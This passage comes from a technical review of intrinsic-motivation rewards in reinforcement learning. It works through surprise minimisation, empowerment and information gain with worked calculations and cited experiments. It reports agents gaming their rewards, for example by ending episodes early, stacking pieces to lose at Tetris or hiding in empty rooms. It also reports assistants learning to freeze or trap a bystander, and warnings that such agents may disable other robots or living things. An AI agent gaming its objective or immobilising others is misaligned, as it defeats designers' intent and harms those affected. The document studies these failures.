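Agents trained on state information gain alone kept the objects in view and mostly left them alone. The clearest evidence comes from the small version of TwoRoom, where they had 55% of the particles in view, about twice the random policy's share, and locked none. An agent with no preference about tagging would have locked some by accident, as the random policy did, so these agents must have learned not to tag. This agrees with the result for the ring, where freezing reduces the information gain from 1 bit per step to 0.

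The evidence is weaker in the large version of TwoRoom, where information-gain agents locked 26% of the particles and the random policy locked 27%. It is also weaker in the box room, where the information-gain agents captured the box 57% of the time, slightly more than the random policy. Rhinehart and colleagues still describe these agents as generally not interfering with the objects.

The entropy of the box's position may explain this. It was 0.97 for the information-gain agent and 0.12 for the random policy, although both captured the box for similar amounts of time. The random policy probably froze the box at some point in many episodes, whereas the information-gain agent stayed close to see it and briefly trapped it in different places. This reward would not discourage that, since trapping and watching give the same information gain on the ring.

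In Doom, the information-gain agent turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth around it. This kept a large, erratically moving object in view, which was hard for the model to predict. The agent killed 0.2 monsters per episode, compared with 14.2 for the random policy. A plot from a related Doom scenario shows information gain jumping when a monster appeared nearby and dropping when a monster vanished after being shot and the next image became predictable. Shooting the monster would therefore have ended this reward until another monster came close.

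Agents trained on the combined reward behaved in much the same way in Doom and killed no monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues say in their summary that this reward led to a high degree of control in every environment, including shooting the monsters, but the kill count contradicts that. In their more detailed account, they suggest that the information-gain part of the reward outweighed the niche-creation part.

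The setting may also have mattered. An agent that cannot walk cannot pin a monster against a wall, so it could not combine confinement with continuing movement as it did with the box. On the ring, watching becomes as good as freezing once the object moves completely at random, and monsters may have moved more randomly than a bouncing particle.

### Looking away

SMiRL agents, which earned reward for unsurprising images, frequently went into the empty room of TwoRoom and left the particles moving. On the ring, hiding and freezing earn this reward equally well, and hiding is easier. The agents' locking figures were well below random, at 25% in the small version and 11% in the large one, which is consistent with hiding. But the agents did not clearly see less than the random policy did. They had 27% of the particles in view in the small version, compared with 28% for the random policy, and in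 the box room they saw the box slightly more often. The claim that they hid therefore depends partly on what the researchers saw them do.

In Doom, where the agent cannot leave the arena, the niche creation agent found another way to avoid the monsters. It shot those in view when they first appeared, then alternated between turning left and turning right, which kept the camera on the area it had just cleared. It saw 0.75 monsters on average, fewer than any other agent. It killed 10 per episode, compared with 14.2 for the random policy, so it was shooting enough monsters to clear its view, not to control the whole arena.

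IC2 agents typically kept rotating in one direction and shot the monsters they found. Certainty agents behaved like niche creation agents but were less effective, with fewer kills and more monsters in view.

The empowerment agents looked at objects somewhat more often than the random policy did in the small version of TwoRoom and in the box room, but they didn't control them. They locked no objects in the small version of TwoRoom. Rhinehart and colleagues explain that empowerment measures an agent's control over what it will observe, which can be high even when the agent doesn't affect an object it cannot see.

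### Where training departed from the ring

The results for niche creation and certainty differed most from the ring calculation. On the ring, hiding gives each of them −3 bits, the lowest value in its row. Yet niche creation agents had the box in view only 1% of the time, and in the large version of TwoRoom neither niche creation nor certainty agents saw the particles at all. In the small version, certainty agents saw them 1% of the time. Agents trained with IC2, for which hiding and freezing tie on the ring, learned to freeze.

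Rhinehart and colleagues attribute IC2's advantage to its bonus for uncertain beliefs, which encourages more exploration than niche creation does. This explanation is plausible and matches what the agents did in Doom, where the IC2 agent kept searching while the niche creation agent settled on a cleared area. But it doesn't explain why niche creation and certainty agents hid, since both rewards should be low for an agent that has lost track of the objects.

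One possible reason is that the learned beliefs did not become uncertain enough when objects were out of view, though this is an inference and not a reported finding. The ring agent's belief spreads over all eight cells when it looks away. A learned model has to predict that unseen particles keep moving and represent the growing number of places they could be. If it loses track of them or becomes overconfident about their positions, its belief is confident even in an empty room, and the agent gets a high certainty reward without finding anything.

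*Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026), a more recent robot-learning paper, avoids this kind of reward because of a similar concern. Its agent handles a jointed object to find the axis along or around which the object moves. The method rewards the drop in the entropy of the agent's belief rather than low entropy itself, because an agent rewarded for low entropy could stand still after its belief had settled and keep collecting the reward. A settled belief about the axis can remain correct because the axis is fixed, whereas an agent with accurate beliefs about a moving particle would have to keep looking at it or freeze it. But a certainty agent whose model had stopped tracking the particles could also stand still and collect just as much reward.

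This would also explain why niche creation did worse than IC2. The niche creation reward is the IC2 reward plus the certainty reward, so if looking at nothing earned a high certainty reward, niche creation agents also had an incentive to do it, while IC2 agents did not. Consistent with this, niche creation agents saw fewer of the objects than IC2 agents in all four environments.

The traces from the box room are some evidence against it. The model's certainty rose when the box came into view, which suggests that it was less certain beforehand. However, none of the plotted episodes follows an agent that never looks at the box, so the traces are inconclusive. A direct test would compare the entropy of the trained model's belief when an agent faces an empty area and when it watches a moving object.

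Training can also get stuck, even when the agent's beliefs are accurate. The control policy learns only from its own recent episodes. If it drifts into the empty room early in training, it stops collecting episodes in which it freezes a particle, so PPO has no examples of freezing to reinforce. This is more likely in the large version of TwoRoom, where particles are harder to find. There, agents trained on niche creation, certainty and empowerment all ended up with no particles in view, while the random policy saw 14% of them.

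For IC2, the tie on the ring requires a constant belief. The trained system's belief also covers the agent's own position and the scenery, so it changes whenever the agent moves, and an agent that tries to stay ignorant does not automatically receive the maximum. Accidental tags also helped, because an untrained agent that tags at random freezes many particles in the small version of TwoRoom, so training could reinforce freezing from the first rounds. This applies equally to niche creation, so it cannot explain the difference between the two rewards.

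### Limits and later work

The experiments show that an intrinsic reward, without any task score, can lead an agent to freeze or trap what it finds. They are less reliable for ranking the rewards, because the 150 test episodes per method come from only three trained agents, and a fourth might have behaved differently. Rhinehart and colleagues conclude that IC2 approached expert-level performance in several environments. This is true for Doom and the small version of TwoRoom, but in the large version IC2 locked 58% of the particles compared with the oracle's 89%, and in the box room it kept the box captured 73% of the time compared with the oracle's 95%.

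The entropy of the particles' positions is also hard to interpret in the large version. It was 3.13 for IC2, 3.40 for the random policy and 1.02 for the oracle, which puts IC2 much closer to random than to the oracle. Its agents probably froze many particles late in the episode, after the particles had visited many cells. The three rewards whose agents locked nothing all scored 3.32, slightly better than the random policy, even though that policy locked 27%. Differences of this size are therefore weak evidence about control.

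The environments made freezing unusually easy. In TwoRoom and the box room, one action permanently stops an object, works whenever the object is close enough and changes the object's colour, so the model can see which objects will stay put. Few things outside a simulation can be stopped this way. Trapping the box against a wall required no special action, so it is better evidence that agents would find ways to confine objects in other environments.

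Rhinehart and colleagues did not test what the agents had learned about motion. They did not report how well each model predicted moving objects or test whether the agents' skills carried over to a new task. The share of particles in view does not measure this learning either, because a frozen particle counts as much as a moving one. In the small version of TwoRoom, agents trained on the combined reward had 94% of the particles in view and had locked 92% of them, so much of what they saw was not moving. Each model also learned from the exploration policy's episodes, so even a good model would not have shown that the controlling agent had explored well.

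A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of these experiments and no later use of the IC2 reward. Keller and colleagues' 24 rewards include neither IC2 nor SMiRL, so their comparison doesn't show how useful a world model either would produce. Viteri and colleagues test different rewards, by calculation instead of training.

The closest follow-up is *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* by Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), including Glen Berseth, who worked on both SMiRL and IC2. According to the paper, rewards for low entropy and rewards for high entropy each work in some environments, depending on how much the environment varies by itself, but neither consistently produces intelligent behaviour. Their agent therefore switches between the two during training, according to how well it can control entropy. All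 four of the 2021 environments contain things that move without the agent's help, so we can't tell from them what IC2 would do in a room where nothing moves until the agent touches it.

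## Rewards for a predictable or controllable world

A designer who wants an agent to gain control can reward it for a predictable world, as surprise-minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL) does, or for a world that responds to its actions, as empowerment does. A SMiRL agent gains by stopping a moving object or getting away from it. An agent that maximises empowerment gains from being able to stop the object, but it loses that ability if it stops the object permanently.

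### What SMiRL rewards

SMiRL's reward depends on a density, a simple probability model that Berseth and colleagues fit to the states already seen in the episode. In their version of Tetris, the board is 4 squares wide and 10 high, so the density consists of 40 probabilities, one per square. Each probability is the fraction of boards so far in which that square was filled. The reward for a new board is the sum of 40 log-probabilities, one for each square. A square that was filled in 9 of the 10 boards so far contributes −0.15 bits if it is filled again and −3.3 bits if it is empty.

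A growing pile keeps filling squares that used to be empty, which lowers the reward, so the agent gets more reward by clearing rows. After 3,000 epochs of training, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost, matching an agent trained on a penalty for losing. The estimated entropy of its boards was 5.2, compared with 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for random network distillation (RND), a method that rewards novelty. The RND agent built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and its game results got worse during training.

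SMiRL also worked in simulated physics, using a density model that stores a mean and variance for each state feature. A two-legged robot sliding towards a cliff learned to brace against the ground at the edge, whereas robots trained to seek novelty jumped off. On a treadmill, SMiRL found a good walking gait only with an added novelty bonus.

In all these environments, things happen to the agent whatever it does. Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable, and measure this by comparing a SMiRL agent and an RND agent with random behaviour. In an unstable environment, random behaviour produces about as much entropy as the novelty-seeking RND agent, and the surprise-minimising SMiRL agent produces far less than either. The table gives the differences in estimated entropy for some of their games, and a more negative sum means a more unstable game.

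| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Berzerk, SMiRL reduced the entropy only slightly below that of random play, so the reward gave the agent little reason to learn anything. The problem is worse in a world without disturbances. When Hugessen and colleagues put a surprise-minimising agent in a static maze, it learned to stand still.

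Some SMiRL agents avoided surprise by ending the episode. In Doom they did so as early as they could, because a new episode returned them to a similar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked their pieces in a single tower, which lost the game but produced few different boards. Every reward in Tetris is zero or negative, so a short game also brings fewer penalties. The researchers changed the game so that a loss clears the board but doesn't end the episode or erase its record of past boards.

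### The dark-room problem

SMiRL draws on the free energy principle, a theory of living things developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* (2021), the theory starts from the idea that organisms stay alive only within a limited range of sensory states, as a human stays on land and not in the sea. Mathematically, this means they keep their surprise low over time. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) distinguishes this technical sense of surprise from the feeling of surprise.

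The dark-room problem is an objection to the idea that organisms minimise surprise. If they did, they should find a dark, silent, empty room, where sensations are perfectly predictable, and stay there, but they don't. Hugessen and colleagues use the same name for the behaviour of artificial agents that settle where nothing random happens and seek no further experience.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the organism expects. An animal's body and evolutionary history lead it to expect food, warmth and movement, so a long stay in a dark room without food would surprise it, however uniform the room is.

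This reply does not help a SMiRL agent, because the agent learns its expectations during the current episode. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) explains that an agent with a model of the world can reduce the mismatch between prediction and observation by adjusting the model or by choosing its actions. A SMiRL agent in a dark room does both. If its density starts by counting each of eight possible observations once, the first dark image has a surprise of 3 bits. After 10 dark images, the next one has a surprise of 0.7 bits, and after 100 it has 0.1 bits. For an animal that always gave the dark image a probability of one in eight, the surprise would stay at 3 bits at every step.

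A designer can supply expectations that last longer. Berseth and colleagues initialized the density model in Tetris with boards showing a box or a checkerboard, and the agent then built similar patterns. But choosing the expected states is close to assigning a task. They note that many active-inference methods encode the task reward as a prior over states, whereas SMiRL normally starts without prior data. Supplied expectations also fade if training on new states continues. If the designer supplies 1,000 states, none of them dark, the next dark image has a surprise of about 3.5 bits after 100 dark steps but only 1 bit after 1,000.

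Even permanent expectations may not stop an agent from freezing a moving object. Suppose the agent always expects the object on the eight-cell ring to be in each cell with equal probability. Its surprise is then 3 bits per step whichever cell the object is in and whether or not it moves, so the agent neither gains nor loses by freezing it. Freezing increases surprise only if the expectations cover changes from one step to the next. The object on the ring moves at every step, so a fixed model of that rule would assign zero probability to the object staying still.

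Another reply is that no room stays comfortable, since an animal that does nothing gets hungry and eventually dies. A designer can imitate this by giving agents a store of energy that every action depletes. Belikov proposes this for empowerment, with unreliable movement when energy runs low and places to recharge, but has not tested it. It would not necessarily get a surprise minimiser out of the dark room, because an agent that has run out of energy also makes very predictable observations. The agents that ended their Doom episodes early show the same weakness. Death takes an animal out of its usual states, but SMiRL has no penalty for an episode that ends.

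### Hiding or freezing

Friston and his co-authors argued that the entropy of sensory observations bounds the entropy of the world's hidden states. If this held for a robot with a camera, the robot could make its images predictable only by making the world predictable too. Rhinehart and colleagues object that the proof relies on a smooth, reversible mapping between states and observations. An agent with a limited view has no such mapping, and it can also make its images predictable by hiding.

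Whether freezing moving objects or hiding from them leads to less surprise depends on the surroundings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each moving object adds 3 bits of surprise per step until the agent freezes it or leaves it behind. Freezing takes 10 steps per object, and reaching an empty room takes 20 steps. If we ignore how earlier states affect the density, the agent accumulates 30 bits of surprise by freezing a single object and 60 by hiding from it. With three objects, the total is 180 bits either way. With five, it is 450 bits for freezing and 300 for hiding, because the agent can leave all the objects at once but has to freeze them one at a time.

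A surprise-minimising agent cannot hide from moving objects if it sees its whole environment. Hugessen and colleagues built a game called Butterflies, in which insects move at random around a grid and the agent can catch them. The agent receives a map of the whole grid at every step, and the surprise minimiser caught the butterflies. In TwoRoom, where agents have a small view and there is an empty room next door, SMiRL agents often hid. In the Atari game Assault, Berseth and colleagues' agent hid on the left of the screen but was also good at shooting ships. In Carnival, their agent reduced the number of moving objects.

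These observations fit the idea that the field of view matters, but the games differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would vary the size of the view within one game. An agent may also fail to find a hiding place that would increase its reward. In the maze with a room that enemies cannot enter, an agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. It succeeded only with an extra reward for visiting rarely visited places.

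### Switching between less and more surprise

A surprise maximiser gets the SMiRL reward with its sign reversed. It explored the static maze well and reached the goal, but it avoided catching butterflies because they add entropy while they fly. Hugessen and colleagues wanted one agent that could do well in both settings, so their adaptive agent chooses before each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. It makes this choice with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options of unknown value. The bandit adds a bonus to each option's average feedback so far, with a larger bonus for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total.

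The feedback after an episode is

f = |H − H_rand| / |H_rand|,

where H is the entropy of the density fitted to the whole episode and H_rand is the average entropy reached by an agent acting at random. The reasoning is that a random agent doesn't respond to what it observes, so a large departure from its entropy, in either direction, is a sign of control.

In the static maze, the adaptive agent settled on maximising surprise and consistently found the goal. In Tetris, it settled on minimising surprise and survived to the 200-step limit. In a 32 by 32 version of Butterflies, it did the same and caught more than half of the insects without any reward for catching them. Results in ready-made games were mixed. In a simplified version of Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, the adaptive agent did about as well as one trained on the game's score. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, good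 play and random play produced similar entropy, so controlling entropy was not a useful guide to the task.

The same feedback can reward freezing in a busy room. The random agent's entropy, H_rand, is the same for both options, so the bandit in effect compares how far the minimiser's entropy falls below H_rand with how far the maximiser's rises above it. Minimising gets the higher reward when H_rand is closer to the maximiser's entropy than to the minimiser's.

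Suppose an agent is in a room with one moving object. It can lower the entropy to 0.4 bits by freezing the object early, or raise it to 3 bits by leaving the object alone. If random actions rarely freeze the object, the random agent's entropy might be 2.8 bits. The feedback is then 0.86 for minimising and 0.07 for maximising, so the bandit chooses minimising and the agent learns to freeze the object. If random actions usually freeze the object early, the random agent's entropy might be 1 bit. The feedback is then 0.6 for minimising and 2 for maximising, so the agent learns to leave the object alone.

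Hugessen and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the density of butterflies in the large grid. When the grid was very crowded, the random agent caught many butterflies by accident, and the adaptive agent maximised surprise and avoided them. When there were very few butterflies, the random agent caught hardly any, and the adaptive agent minimised surprise and caught almost all of them. At densities in between, the adaptive agent kept switching between the two objectives. The feedback therefore leads the agent to leave moving objects alone only where random behaviour would have stopped many of them.

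The feedback also depends on what the designer uses as the state. If the state is a camera image with a limited view, an agent that faces a wall for the whole episode also reaches low entropy, and the bandit's feedback does not distinguish this from freezing.

### Empowerment and the option to freeze

The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), with I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s),

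where A is the agent's action, S′ is the next state and the maximum is over all ways of mixing the available actions. The first entropy is high when the agent's actions can lead to many different states. The second is low when each action has a predictable result. In Belikov's example, an agent in the middle of an open grid can move in four directions, each with a certain outcome, so its empowerment is 2 bits. The definition extends to several steps by replacing the single action with a sequence.

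Permanent freezing reduces empowerment. Suppose the agent is next to the object on the ring and can tag it or wait. If the agent waits, the object moves one cell left or right, and if the agent tags it, the object stays where it is permanently. The object's next position shows which action the agent took, so the choice contributes 1 bit. After tagging, the agent can no longer affect the object's position, so the object contributes 0 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher if the agent stays near the object without tagging it.

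In practice, training often uses the information carried by the agent's actual mix of actions, which Belikov calls on-policy empowerment. Under this reward, the agent has to tag occasionally to earn anything from the option, but it earns more in total by tagging rarely. If it tags with probability 1/2 at each step, it earns 1 bit per step but freezes the object after two steps on average, so its expected total is 2 bits. If it tags with probability 1/100, it earns only 0.08 bits per step, but its expected total over 150 steps is 6.3 bits.

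This would fit the result in the small version of TwoRoom, where Rhinehart and colleagues' empowerment agents locked no particles. The box room results don't support it, since the agents there captured the box about as often as the random policy did.

Stopping an object can increase empowerment if the agent can still move it afterwards. Suppose an object on a long row drifts one cell left or right at random, and the agent can push it two cells left, two cells right or not at all. The possible results of the three choices overlap, so empowerment is at most 1 bit. If the agent first stops the drift, the three choices lead to three different cells, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Locking the object permanently in place would reduce empowerment to 0, so an agent seeking empowerment would have reason to steady the object but not to lock it.

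### Getting stuck at a controllable object

Empowerment does not decline as an object becomes familiar. Belikov warns that an agent might keep flipping a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to control and gives immediate, predictable feedback. If the agent can set the switch to any of 16 positions, it receives 4 bits per step for as long as it stays there. This is twice as much as it would receive in the middle of the open grid, but it learns nothing about the rest of the room.

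Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, observed something similar in a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent that counted the outcomes of its actions and received empowerment as its reward stayed in its starting state for all 10,000 steps, probably because its model initially gave every outcome of an untried action equal probability, which made unexplored places appear uncontrollable. A second agent, which learned its own representation from images, explored the room where it started but never got through the narrow exit.

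In further tests, Mantiuk and colleagues found that empowerment agents settled into a "comfort zone" in deterministic worlds but roamed continuously in worlds with random changes, where standing still wasn't enough to keep control. Belikov thinks agents probably can't solve the problem by themselves, and suggests that limited resources and other agents could disrupt such habits. He adds that other agents might not help if, for example, they behave very predictably or each keeps to its own toy.

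### When the moving object is alive or is another agent

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that agents with niche-based rewards may learn to disable other robots or destroy living things. However, an agent might leave living things alone if it estimated that cooperating with them would be a better way to avoid future uncertainty.

The exception applies when another agent makes the world more stable. Suppose a neighbour's movements add 2 bits of uncertainty per step, but it also keeps five objects in place that would each add 1 bit if they moved. Disabling the neighbour would remove 2 bits and add 5. The agent would have to foresee this, and it would have no reason to spare a neighbour that didn't stabilise anything. It might also learn to keep the five objects in place itself, and then it would no longer need the neighbour.

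The warning is a conjecture, because each of the four environments in the 2021 study contained only one trained agent. The agents shot game monsters and caught simulated butterflies, which follow simple rules and don't learn from being hunted. The study didn't test how two agents with niche-based rewards would treat each other.

In the closest measured case, the agent had a different kind of reward. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained an assistant to help one simulated user in a 5 by 5 grid that also contained a bystander. They rewarded the assistant either for the user's empowerment or for progress towards the goal it inferred the user had. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment, measured over three steps, was lower than with an assistant acting at random. They tested 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

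| What the assistant could do | Disempowered bystanders, reward for user's empowerment | Disempowered bystanders, reward for user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the assistant with the freeze action repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Other assistants restricted the bystander without freezing it. An assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in the corner where it started, because the user never had a goal there.

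The reason for the 96% figure is less certain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements act as noise that interferes with the user's inferred goal, and that freezing removes it. They think the empowerment reward avoids this because its calculation already assumes a randomly moving bystander. But if the calculation keeps that assumption while the bystander is frozen, freezing cannot improve the score, and the low freezing rate may be due more to this shortcut than to empowerment itself. The comparison is also lenient, since an assistant acting at random sometimes freezes the bystander too.

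These assistants' reward was not intrinsic, because it depended on another party's benefit. The result still shows that an agent can learn to immobilise another without being rewarded for it, and that this depends heavily on the objective. With the same freeze action available, the rate was 27% under one reward and 96% under the other.

An agent that seeks its own empowerment benefits more from another agent if that agent keeps responding. Belikov describes two agents exchanging messages. If the second has a different, fixed reply to each message, the first can control what it observes next by choosing what to send. With 16 possible messages, this gives the first agent 4 bits of empowerment per exchange, even if the messages accomplish nothing. Disabling the partner would end this reward. But a submissive partner would be just as valuable as a cooperative one. Belikov guesses, by analogy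 with biology, that agents pursuing their own empowerment may end up competing with or dominating one another.

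## Information-gain rewards and the incentive to keep an object moving

An agent that maximises information gain loses reward if it permanently freezes an object, as does one that maximises empowerment. How long this loss discourages freezing depends on whether the agent is rewarded for finding out where the object is or for learning how it moves.

### Where the box is and how boxes move

Let U_t be the entropy of the agent's belief just before it looks at step t, and B_t the entropy just after. State information gain is

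G_t = U_t − B_t.

On the eight-cell ring, an agent that watches the object has U_t = 1 and B_t = 0, so it gains 1 bit per step.

Model information gain concerns the unknown parameters of the agent's model, written θ. It is the average, over the observations the agent might make next, of

KL(p(θ | new observation, past data) ‖ p(θ | past data)).

This is hard to compute directly because the agent would have to update its model for every possible observation. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equivalent form that needs only predictions:

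H[p(s′ | s, a)] − E_θ H[p(s′ | s, a, θ)].

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the average uncertainty it would still have if it knew θ. The difference is the part of its uncertainty that comes from not knowing the rule of motion.

Suppose the ring object moves clockwise with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and the agent initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before the first move, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.72, so the model information gain is 0.28 bits. The table shows how the two gains change if the object has moved equally often in both directions.

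| Moves watched so far | State information gain from the next move | Model information gain from the next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.279 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

State information gain stays at 1 bit for as long as the object moves, while model information gain shrinks as the agent's estimate of the probability improves. At the start, the agent can expect to learn 1.66 bits about the probability from 20 moves and 3.03 bits from 150, so it gives up almost half of what it could have learned in the episode if it freezes the object after 20 moves. An agent that has already watched 1,000 moves gives up less than 0.1 bits by freezing the object for the next 130 steps.

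Model information gain can even reward freezing the object once. If the agent thinks the tag action is equally likely to freeze the object or do nothing, it learns at least 1 bit by trying it, compared with 0.28 bits from watching the first move, so a short-sighted agent would tag the object immediately. An agent that plans for the whole episode would do better to watch first and tag near the end. Once the agent knows what tagging does, it has no reason to tag again.

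### Certainty and information gain over many steps

Rhinehart and colleagues treat low belief entropy and high state information gain as equivalent aims, which is right for a single look but not for a whole episode. Over T steps, the gains add up to

G_1 + … + G_T = B_0 − B_T + Σ (U_t − B_{t−1}).

The last sum is the uncertainty that the object's motion adds between one look and the next. If the agent sees the object from beginning to end, B_0 and B_T are both 0 and the whole reward is that sum. Watching the object move for 150 steps gives 150 bits, while freezing it after 20 steps gives 20. The certainty reward adds up to 0 in both cases. The agent therefore gains more information by letting the object keep moving, because the motion renews the agent's uncertainty at every step.

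An agent with only one object to watch gains less information if it looks away. After two unseen steps, the ring object is back where it started with probability 1/2, or two cells away in either direction with probability 1/4 each. One look then gives 1.5 bits, whereas watching both steps would have given 2. But if there are two rings and the agent can see only one at a time, it gains 1.5 bits per step by alternating between them and only 1 bit per step by watching one, so freezing either object would reduce its reward.

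An agent can also make the world more uncertain. Suppose a kick sends the object to any of the eight cells with equal probability but also blurs the camera, so that the image shows only which pair of neighbouring cells the object is in. The kick raises U_t to 3 bits and leaves B_t at 1 bit, so the agent gains 2 bits per step. This is twice what it would gain by only watching, but it is less certain where the object is.

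### The noisy television

When the object is in full view, Rhinehart and colleagues' state information gain equals the surprise of the observed move. The updated belief puts all its probability on one cell, so its KL divergence from the prediction is minus the logarithm of that cell's predicted probability. The reward is then the same as in curiosity based on prediction error, which has a well-known weakness.

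An agent rewarded for prediction errors may stop in front of a television showing static. It can never predict the next image, so it keeps earning rewards but learns nothing. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, attribute this noisy-TV problem to a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues, and cite a 1991 warning about the same weakness. They distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on itself, for example with a remote control. In both cases, the agent treats randomness that no amount of data can remove (aleatoric uncertainty) as ignorance that more data would reduce (epistemic uncertainty).

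An agent rewarded for surprise may prefer the television even when it knows exactly how random the television is. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a choice between a display that produces random digits by a known rule and an inspection that answers an open question about the world but turns the display off. A reward for surprise makes the display the better choice at every discount factor, while a reward for information about the world favours the inspection.

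An agent rewarded for prediction error may watch a randomly moving object, like a noisy television, long after it has learned the rule of motion, because it still can't predict each movement. Freezing the object would remove the errors that earn the reward, so the agent has no incentive to do it. This is a failure if the designer wants exploration, but it does protect the object from interference.

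The protection depends on what the agent has to predict. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that is rewarded when a model wrongly infers its action from images taken before and after the action. If the agent presses an object straight into the ground, the object stays still however hard the agent pushes, so the images don't reveal the force. The agent can therefore keep causing prediction errors by holding the object still. The paper gives this as an example of an unlearnable problem, not as observed behaviour.

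### Ensemble disagreement and Bayesian bonuses

One remedy is to reward disagreement between several models, as Rhinehart and colleagues' exploration policy does. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the ring object moving clockwise and another assigns 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, measures their disagreement.

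If the object is equally likely to go either way, the average prediction is already correct, so a reward based on that prediction's error would not reflect the disagreement. Caron and colleagues show that this difference is the predictive formula for model information gain, with the ensemble standing in for the agent's beliefs about θ. They call such rewards Bayesian because the rewards depend on how much the data would change those beliefs.

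They also prove that model information gain converges to zero as data accumulate, provided that the agent's initial beliefs allow for the true rule of motion and the data can distinguish it from the alternatives. For one class of models, the gain shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the rule is. With d = 3, halving the gain takes 8 times as much data if α = 3, and 32 times as much if the rule is rougher, with α = 1. An object that moves in a complicated way therefore keeps yielding information for longer.

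One test of model information gain used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's motion was noisy, either equally everywhere or more so at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. When the car was driven at random, model information gain fell towards zero with either kind of noise, whereas prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero.

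In the next test, the agent used its model to simulate 10 possible futures of 100 steps each and trained its policy on them. It solved the task within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs under uniform noise and 18 of 20 under varying noise when model information gain was added to the task reward. When the bonus was predictive entropy instead, it succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. An agent that received the same information-gain bonus but didn't plan did no better than random driving under uniform noise.

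Planning should also affect whether an agent freezes an object, although none of these tests included an object that the agent could freeze. An agent that imagines the next 100 steps can account for the information it would lose by stopping an object early. But once its models agreed about how the object moves, the agent would no longer count that loss.

### Learning progress

Another remedy rewards the agent for improvements in its predictions. In Hou and colleagues' method, the software updates a prediction model at regular intervals. A second network learns to estimate how large the model's error was before the latest update. The reward is

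estimated log error before the update − actual log error after it.

For a television showing static, both terms are equally high, so the average reward is about zero. The second network provides an average for comparison. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that comparing the new model with one particular earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

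In a simple test with pictures of handwritten digits, one picture was always followed by an identical copy and another by a randomly chosen digit. The learning-progress reward fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 training steps. A competing method, which subtracts the expected noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to do the same and gave the two pictures different rewards until then.

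The researchers also ran agents in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. The learning-progress agent visited an average of 1,434 places when one wall displayed static and 1,340 when its idle action brought up random photographs. The paper states that this agent explored most in every version of the maze, but in its results for the noise-free maze, a method that rewards distance from earlier states ranked first with 1,276 places. The learning-progress agent's reported average over all three versions implies that it visited about 1,269 places in the noise-free maze.

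Their version of Mountain Car is more relevant to freezing. It adds an action that replaces the agent's observation with random numbers and holds the car in place for as long as the agent keeps choosing that action. The table shows the share of 100 position-and-speed bins that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without the noise action | With the noise action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
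| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The learned features in the last row are those that help infer the agent's own action. Using them is meant to remove noise the agent cannot influence, but here the agent causes the noise itself. An agent attracted to the random numbers would keep the car still to see them, which would explain the low coverage. However, coverage alone doesn't show how often the agents chose that action.

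Learning progress lost the least coverage. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, since its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points between runs. Without noise, ensemble disagreement clearly covered more.

### How a cure for noise can bring freezing back

If a reward attracts agents to noise, a designer may add a penalty for unpredictability. The agent can then avoid the penalty by stopping whatever is unpredictable. This is an inference from the formulas, and the experiments only partly test it.

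The method that subtracts expected noise shows how it could happen. Its reward is

squared prediction error − λ × predicted variance,

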